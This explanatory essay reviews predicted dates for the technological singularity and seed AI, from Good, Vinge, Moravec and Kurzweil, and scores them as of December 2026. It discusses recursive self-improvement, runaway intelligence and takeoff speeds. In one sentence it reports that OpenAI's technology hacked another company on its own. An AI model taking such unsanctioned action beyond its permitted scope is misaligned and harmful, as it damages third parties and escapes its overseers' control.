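# Predicted arrival dates for the singularity and seed AI, 1993 to 2010, and how they stand in December 2026

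## What was predicted and what would count as its arrival

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when intelligence greater than any human's comes into existence and changes the world faster than people can follow. Futurists took the word from mathematics and physics, where it describes points such as x = 0 for the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and the centre of a black hole, where density is in theory infinite. Its use for a moment in human history dates to the 1950s, when, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann talked of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity". Between 1993 and 2010, a small group of writers and researchers predicted dates for the singularity or for the machines that would bring it about.

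Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave a window of 2005 to 2030 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extrapolated the price of computing to the point where a machine would have the power of a brain, and sketched the robots that would follow. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech and text recognition systems, drew similar curves and extended them to 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which planned to build its own self-improving AI by about 2010. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Several working AI researchers also gave dates.

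These people did not all reach their dates independently. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced 18 of 65 published forecasts to one tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Its members met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or corresponded with people who did. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among people who made their forecasts independently.

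### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge and Kurzweil both quote an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
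3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.
5. Human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

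Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, and gives no reason to think that anyone can build one, let alone when. He addressed those questions separately and very briefly. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since human brains are easier to produce by reproduction. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. He gave no calculation to support that figure. If going from ordinary ability to far beyond the best human's takes fifty years of work instead, machines of human ability could exist for a long time before any intelligence explosion.

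Step 4 also needs a premise that Good did not supply, since each successive machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared the runaway to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence has to trigger an average of more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and then the machine stops improving. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than a hundred times as much improvement as the first, and the process continues until it meets a physical limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but his premises do not determine k. Yudkowsky later treated this as an open problem of how much more intelligence a mind gains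 when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself.

How quickly a runaway unfolds may depend on what the machines improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Software improvements are delayed only by the time it takes to train new models, while making more chips requires building new factories, so a runaway that needs all three loops would unfold more slowly than one that software can sustain alone.

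Good also predicted when his machine would arrive, and Muehlhauser collected the predictions. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives 1972 to 1989. This guess was conditional on success within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His best-known prediction, in the 1965 paper, was that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

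Good's forecast failed, as no such machine existed by the end of the twentieth century or by the end of 2004, the latest year in his last range. He was more accurate about how the machine would work. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease. This fairly describes the AI systems of the 2020s, except that he thought the artificial neurons might signal to one another by tiny radio transmitters.

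### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Good's loop starts with a machine that already outdoes people at everything. Yudkowsky proposed starting with a much less capable machine, for which he coined the term "seed AI". A seed AI begins below human level but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky helped to create, adds that the program rewrites its own source code without human intervention and might begin with minimal intelligence. On this view, the hard part is getting the starting conditions right.

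A seed AI would advance through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes this from ordinary self-improvement, which has existed for decades. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets better at chess but not at writing programs that learn. A compiler, which turns source code into a running program, can compile its own source code and become faster, but a second pass produces the same compiler, so its k, as defined above, is close to zero.

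The arrival of seed AI depends mainly on whether somebody finds the right design. If a program can start improving itself from a low level of ability, its builders may not have to wait for a computer as powerful as a brain, and trends in computing prices give little guidance about the date. Yudkowsky has written that the kind of Singularity he works on has "little to do with Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A small team can hope to find the right design on a schedule, and the Singularity Institute set one. It also published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long technical plan for making such an AI benevolent.

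Writers have since used "intelligence explosion" more loosely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, defines it in its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* as a rapid rise from a "relatively modest" level of intelligence to a superhuman one. That starting point is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Good's.

### Four events under one name

People who talk about "the singularity" may have any of four events in mind.

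Brain-equivalent hardware is a computer that performs as many operations per second as a brain does. Whether it has arrived depends on how fast the brain is estimated to compute, and estimates differ widely. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil used in 2005, choosing one over the other moves the date by about 23 years.

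Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. Even once computers are fast enough, somebody has to write or train the software. Vinge anticipated false starts in that work, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Forecasters use different tests for human-level AI. Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Somebody concerned with employment might instead require a machine that can do most jobs, and a machine could pass either test while failing the other.

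Vinge lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise, not all of which require AI: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguishes weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might go through a thousand years of dog life without one human insight.

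The remaining event is the runaway, which happens when a self-improving AI has k above 1. It does not have to come last, because a working seed AI would start improving itself from below the human level. A superhuman machine would never run away if its k were below 1.

The dates given for around 2010 show why these events need to be judged separately. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for the whole brain, around the end of that decade. The Singularity Institute was aiming at a seed AI for about the same time. If the supercomputer arrived in 2010 and the seed AI did not, 2010 would be right as a date for brain-equivalent hardware but wrong as a date for self-improving AI. Anyone who had recorded both as "the singularity by 2010" could not score the forecast.

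### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

Vinge treats the Singularity as an event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He compares it to the rise of human life on Earth and calls it a point where "our models must be discarded", because people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. He reads von Neumann's remark as a comment on ordinary progress, which he thinks would produce only a glut of technical riches without superhuman minds.

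*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth stays finite throughout, though it will look vertical to people without enhancement, and Kurzweil thinks they can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond. He predicts $1,000 computers with the capacity of a brain by 2020, software to match by the end of the 2020s, and the Singularity in 2045. Asked whether machines that match human intelligence and then far surpass it are the Singularity, he answers, "No, that's just the precursor." For him, the Singularity comes when the machine intelligence created in one year is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence of 2005.

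Vinge defines the Singularity as the arrival of the first superhuman machine, which Kurzweil treats as a precursor. If that machine appeared in 2031, Vinge's prediction would have missed by a year, while Kurzweil's would remain undecided because its date would still be fourteen years away.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why a profound and disruptive transformation should wait for Kurzweil's billionfold figure in the mid-2040s, when the machines he expects in the early 2030s look quite capable of causing one. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay argues that extending today's version of Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the strong form of Vinge's claim, that nobody can predict what happens after that point, and the strong form of Good's, that progress will then depart from the old curve and run at the speed of machines. Kurzweil replies that his curve already includes the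 effect of machines redesigning themselves, which keeps the acceleration going once people can no longer keep up. That may be so, but a curve fitted to a century of human engineering is poor evidence about engineering by machines, and the 2045 date depends more on that curve than the dates for the 2020s do.

### Scoring a date

A dated forecast is met if the event happened by the deadline, missed if the deadline passed without it, and open if the deadline is still ahead. It is unscorable if its wording does not make clear what would count. Kurzweil's billionfold figure may be unscorable because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. If the figure is read as calculations per second, people can check it, but only as a claim about hardware.

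A window such as Vinge's can be wrong in two ways, since he said he would be surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030, while a forecast that something will happen "by" a given year is wrong only if it hasn't happened by then. A wider window is more likely to be right but less useful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly told a journalist that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years", a range whose upper limit is beyond the lifetime of anyone who heard him.

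A target date, by contrast, is the year by which someone intends to finish a project. A person can work towards 2010 while thinking that 2020 is more likely, or that the project will probably fail. If the project is unfinished when the year ends, it has missed its target, but how badly the planner misjudged depends on how likely they originally thought they were to meet it.

Most of the forecasters never stated such odds, which makes them hard to fault. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Good's "more probable than not" could mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. At 51 percent, his miss scores 0.26, about the same as a forecast of 50 percent would. At 95 percent, it scores 0.90, close to the maximum penalty of 1. Vinge's "surprised" is a little stronger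 than Good's phrase, but it is not a number either. Surveys of the time also lacked probabilities. When 67 British and American computer scientists were asked in 1972 when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent answered within 20 years and 42 percent answered more than 50, but as far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody asked how sure they were.

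## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract opens with the essay's most quoted line: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge added that the human era would end shortly after that. He was more exact in the body of the essay, where he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The two statements have different deadlines, 2023 and 2030, and may not concern the same event. As a result, some people have declared the forecast wrong several years early.

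### The argument from hardware

Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades, which he expected to continue until machines could support a better mind than a person's. Of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, only the biological one looked independent of that trend. But in a 2003 note to the essay, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he remarked that biology also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

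Vinge also gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but having several routes raises the chance of success only to the extent that they can fail separately. He gave no probabilities, but suppose for illustration that each of the four has a 30 percent chance of success by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Now suppose that all four depend on hardware, which has a 60 percent chance of improving enough, and that each route then has an independent 50 percent chance. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 56 percent, because a stall in hardware would stop all four.

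Some expert opinion also supported the dates. Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker, had held the August 1992 workshop to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. Participants disagreed about the brain's computing power, but most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware was ten to forty years away from matching it. Counted from the workshop, that means 2002 to 2032, a range with almost the same midpoint as Vinge's window. Vinge did not say that he based his window on this estimate. If he did, he left very little time for software, which he expected to lag behind the hardware. By his own reasoning, a superhuman machine would have been very unlikely in 2030 if hardware had matched the brain only that year.

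Vinge may have been thinking mainly of routes other than AI for the early part of the window. He thought "intelligence amplification", his name for making people smarter with computers, was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human brain. He proposed allowing human-computer teams into chess tournaments. He also wrote that the Internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the Singularity first.

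### Platt's complaint and the year 2023

Charles Platt, a fellow science fiction writer, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the last thirty years. Good's predictions, which began in 1959, support Platt's point. Anyone can repeat a prediction of "within thirty years" each year, so the deadline never arrives. Vinge therefore gave calendar years in the essay to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity".

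Some people who track predictions have ignored the correction. The *Vernor Vinge* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions about AI, lists 2023 as the predicted arrival and marks the forecast as closed because neither superhuman intelligence nor the end of the human era had come by then. The entry leaves out the window, which ends in 2030, 37 years after the essay.

It is fairer to judge Vinge by his window of 2005 to 2030 than by the sentence just before he mentions Platt. In that sentence, he writes that he believes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and not merely the means to create it, will occur during the next thirty years. Taken alone, that prediction failed, since nobody had built such a machine by the end of March 2023, so the scorekeepers have some basis for their view. But two sentences later he restates it in calendar years, saying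 he wants to be more specific.

The abstract's claim that the means would exist by 2023 cannot be scored yet. People can have the means to build something before they build it, and outsiders may recognise the means only afterwards. If developers build a machine by 2030 that surpasses people at everything, using larger versions of the neural networks of 2023, Vinge's defenders could reasonably say that the means existed on time. If that approach stalls, the means did not exist by 2023.

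### What Vinge said later

Vinge, who died in March 2024, never moved the window. In his 2003 notes he still considered it reasonable. McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked him at roughly the halfway point whether the forecast was on track, and he said it was. In July 2010 he told a conference on applications of AI that the Singularity, on the original schedule, was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future (Vinge, 2010). Supercomputers had by then passed a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second, which he thought kept hardware on the course Moravec had projected. He repeated the 2030 date to Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, and in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018).

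Vinge kept the dates but added conditions. In 2009 he amended the forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war, which is reasonable, and no such catastrophe has happened. By 2018 he was saying that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030 "if such a development is possible". This condition weakens the forecast more, because if 2031 comes without a superhuman intelligence, someone could conclude that such a thing is impossible and that the forecast therefore never applied. The 1993 wording doesn't include this condition, so it is the better version to score.

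It is also unclear how surprised Vinge would have been. In September 1998 he joined an online discussion of his essay and ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called the exercise "really foolish" (Vinge 1998, *Singularity*). He ranked a very sudden takeoff from "fine-grained" systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked computers inside everyday objects, as the most likely. The second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merger of humanity and its networks. The four outcomes did not include AI as a project in its own right.

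Five years after the essay, Vinge ranked failure as more likely than most of the ways he could be right. He gave no percentages, and second place in a list of five or more could mean 15 percent or 40. Either way, "surprised" seems to have meant something well short of certainty. The ranking also shows that he did not expect the route that now looks most promising. As late as 2009 he told McCauley that pure AI "has been in eclipse", though he added that the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some surprises. If a machine of the current kind meets the forecast, he will have been right about the date even though he had rated that route less likely than others.

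In February 2007, Vinge adopted a stricter definition of the Singularity. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes it as the point at which people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The 1993 essay requires only "greater than human intelligence", without saying in what respects. Vinge used the stricter wording in a 2010 talk, where he also said that the schedule held. He thus applied the old dates to a more demanding event, apparently without regarding it as a change.

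### Signs of failure

Vinge distrusted simple extrapolation more than his 1993 argument suggests. In April 2005, Vinge (2005) advised a conference of systems programmers not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. He had done this himself since 1993, and he described in some detail what people would see if the Singularity were not coming.

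The earliest such sign would be hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s. Vinge expected this if single neurons compute far more than most people believe, or if philosophers such as John Searle are right that a program cannot by itself produce a mind. In either case, engineers would never automate the design of ever more complex machines. The world would have some very powerful computers and would probably regard the period as a golden age, but no machine would ever become conscious.

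The levelling did not happen, at least not in the form he described. Single-processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers responded by using many processors in parallel, and total computing power kept rising through the petaflop machines Vinge mentioned in 2010. This removes only one reason to expect failure, since hardware could have kept improving while software made no progress.

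By 2003 Vinge regarded this as the best argument against the Singularity, and he wrote that his 1993 essay had missed it. In his notes he proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. The formula is E = c log H, where E is the software's maximum effectiveness, H is the power of the hardware and c is a constant. Doubling E requires squaring H, so starting from a computer that performs 10^6 operations per second, the first doubling takes 10^12 and the second takes 10^24. If hardware improved exponentially, software would improve by only a fixed amount each year. Vinge gave no unit for effectiveness, so nobody can test the formula directly, but he described what a world that obeyed it would look like.

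He called that world the "Age of Failed Dreams" in his 2007 talk, and described its onset as a chain of events:

1. Writing software remains a branch of engineering, done step by step by people.
2. Projects that try to exploit faster hardware fail in more and more spectacular ways, until no amount of money can hide the failure.
3. Buyers lose interest in advanced hardware that nobody can put to proper use.
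4. Manufacturers slow down their schedules, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
5. Research on new materials stagnates, partly for lack of new computers to support it.
6. Most people are unsurprised when strong AI fails to appear.

The first step in this chain was easy to believe in 2007, when Vinge could point to very expensive software projects at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control that had never worked. Software projects still fail, but the first step no longer holds, because much new software no longer comes from people working step by step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers in October 2026 that AI systems were now better at software development than the vast majority of the world's software engineers. Clark (2026) reports in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*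 that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He has an interest in the product, and the volume of code is a poor measure of its value. Even so, this evidence is hard to reconcile with an age in which nobody can make use of better hardware. Buyers have not lost interest either, and AI developers have become the most eager customers for advanced chips.

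In 2003 Vinge named two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying "biological paradigms" to massively parallel computers. By April 2005 he expected programming to become something like training or teaching for the biggest projects, where customers cannot say exactly what they want but are sure they will recognise it. He listed neural networks among the methods and thought the hardware might at last be good enough for them. He predicted that such software would waste far more computing power than even the most careless programmers of 2005 did, and he wondered whether anyone should trust it with people's lives. This describes the large neural networks of the 2020s better than anything in the 1993 essay.

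Twenty years after the essay, a contributor to Edge (2013), a website of essays by scientists and writers, had already declared the prediction a failure, writing that "all the symptoms are absent". The contributor argued that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that a Singularity had no business model and no powerful group that wanted one. This was a defensible description of 2013 but a poor guide to the next thirteen years. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are large businesses, and the head of one and a founder of the other now say publicly that the Singularity has begun.

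### Signs of approach

Vinge also described signs to expect if the Singularity was coming. The most concrete was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work was left to a steadily smaller elite and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true.

Automation has certainly moved up to higher-level work. Vinge's examples in 1993 were programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which spared people low-level drudgery, and the AI of 2026 writes software and proves theorems. The evidence that automation has caused unemployment is much weaker. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported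 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no drop in the total number of people employed. According to the Head Topics article *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly touches, which suggests that something else explains at least part of the decline there.

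A shrinking elite would start roughly with beginners losing jobs while experienced workers keep theirs. But a weak economy for school leavers would look similar, and none of these results amounts to the mass unemployment Vinge had in mind. So far, this sign has appeared in tasks but mostly not in jobs.

Vinge expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster and faster, and the idea of the Singularity to spread until everyone took it for granted. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that this might only reflect his imagination fading with age. Nobody has measured the delay properly, but his own idea has spread widely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled in July 2026 that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had mostly discussed the singularity over lunch, as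 a remote possibility. Three months later Clark quoted Vinge's essay to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund.

Vinge's remaining sign was that the event that set off the Singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He thought this was possible because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already spread across the Internet very quickly, and early humans had changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could.

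The abrupt version of the singularity, which Vinge in 1998 considered the most likely, has not happened so far. AI systems do surprise their makers on a smaller scale. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. But an existing system doing something alarming is far short of a new kind of mind appearing overnight.

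### Claims that the singularity has begun

Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026 that we are now inside the singularity and that this is the moment, as Küstür (2026) reported in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*. He described a change that is happening quietly, without the sudden and uncontrolled break familiar from science fiction.

Clark gave a fuller argument in his IMF lecture in Bangkok on 17 October. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun, though his introduction to the published text referred more cautiously to its "early stages". Most of his evidence came from science. Mathematicians had used AI on famous problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, often with the AI supplying the core insight. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and find candidates for new drugs, and AI systems were increasingly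 able to run laboratory equipment remotely. He thought the most important point was that all these abilities come from the same underlying technology, and mostly from a single model. He also expected AI to help build its successors, which it has already begun to do.

In late November, after a week of remarkable results in mathematics and computer science, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the moment looked and felt much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. Alvy (2026) translated the remark into Spanish in *Singulari-ya*. Aaronson described only a resemblance, so his claim is weaker than Altman's.

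The replies have been mixed. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, found experts divided over whether AI had reached the threshold. van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test to apply but reached different verdicts. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote more bluntly, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. He also reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he thought had already covered nearly all of the current claims. His joke about fusion repeats a complaint Platt made 33 years earlier. It is a good criticism of people who keep predicting the singularity in "twenty years", but it applies less well to Vinge, who named a final year and did not change it.

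Part of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. Clark told his audience that it is a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support. But in the sentence Clark quoted, Vinge wrote that progress will be much more rapid when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, so for Vinge the superhuman mind comes first and causes the acceleration. Most of Clark's examples show AI contributing to progress. They are evidence that acceleration may be coming, and Clark put the general speed-up of science in "the coming years", but they do not establish that the mind Vinge described already exists.

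In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or even more than a century. Two years later he allowed that a soft takeoff might take only years, and in September 2005 he added that its exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate" (Vinge 2005). Early in a soft takeoff, well-informed people would therefore be likely to disagree about whether the singularity had begun, but they would be just as likely to disagree during a long period of ordinary technical progress that caused a good deal of excitement. The question has to be settled by looking at what the machines can do.

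### Whether the AI of 2026 exceeds human intelligence

The 1993 phrase "greater than human intelligence" is loose, but Vinge's own remarks limit how loosely one can read it. He thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he noted that chess programs could already beat almost everybody. He counted neither as the Singularity. In 1998 he recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought people and their networks had merged into something superhuman centuries earlier. On that view, the Singularity came long before 2005 and Vinge's forecast had failed before he made it. A sensible loose reading therefore requires a machine that does better than the best people in several demanding kinds of intellectual work, not just one game, and that supplies much of the thinking itself instead of serving only as a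 good tool.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the best mathematicians had worked on it since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge steered the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

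This is the kind of human and computer team that Vinge recommended in 1993, but the work was divided differently. Vinge expected the person to contribute intuition and the machine to contribute speed. Here, by Alpöge's own account, the machine was ahead of the mathematician at the hardest stage.

That proof is one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a period of many AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for one year was four, so the recent pace is about sixteen times the old record. Counterexamples, which a fast machine can search for by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human results of the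 past decade, so AI has relied on them slightly less than people have.

It is hard to call this general superiority, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can make many attempts and have each one checked automatically. Most intellectual work has no such check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent.

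The kinds of mistake the models made are more informative than the averages. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would be a particular handicap in a machine meant to improve itself, since it would have to recognise which of its attempts was an improvement. The test covers only one organisation's work, and Epoch AI's staff are specialists, so a model can fall short of them and still do better than most people would. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

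These results show that current models do not meet the strict definition, which requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The models fall behind capable people in choosing what matters in a body of evidence and in judging the quality of work, and either weakness is enough to rule them out. Confirming that a machine met the definition would take a long list of tests that nobody has drawn up.

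By the loose definition, however, there is a good case in December 2026 that greater-than-human intelligence has arrived, in the ordinary and incomplete sense in which a genius is more intelligent than other people. AI now does mathematics that the best mathematicians tried and failed to do, and the same models are very strong at programming. On that reading, Vinge's forecast is met, well inside his window. But he expected a superhuman mind to bring a runaway that would end the human era within months, or perhaps days, and people still choose the problems, own the machines and judge most of the results. Vinge also set the stricter test himself, in 2007, and said in 2010 that the original dates applied to it. His forecast is best recorded as open until the end of 2030.

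## Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for a computer as powerful as a brain

Vinge expected hardware to overtake the brain but relied on other people's estimates of when. Moravec and Kurzweil each calculated a date from estimates of how fast the brain computes and how quickly computing gets cheaper. They started from nearly the same price of computing in the late 1990s, but their estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of one or two hundred.

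### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a paper submitted in December 1997, Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work on video images. His estimate runs as follows:

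1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten such images a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
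5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the shakiest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would cut the estimate to 10^12, because the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (about 100 billion against 100 million).

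In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that retinal and brain tissue differ too much for a comparison by volume. Moravec answered that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, so the computing done by a piece of tissue should depend on its volume. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than ordinary brain tissue. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina because vision is important and the retina has to be thin and transparent, but the need to be thin and transparent may also have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

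Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Sandberg made a rough estimate from the signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex and got 10^16 per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec had a low opinion of this method because the amount of useful computation from a given number of signals depends heavily on how the cells are organised.

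Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, in which case the near-equal match supported the estimate.

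This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to a computer running 10^16 instructions per second, Deep Blue would have had about one three-thousandth of its power. It would be just as plausible that a brain evolved for moving about and dealing with other people uses that fraction of its capacity on chess.

### Moravec's date and how it moved

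The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. They did, and the fastest machine of 2008 performed 10^15 operations per second. But he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". He predicted that such computers would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

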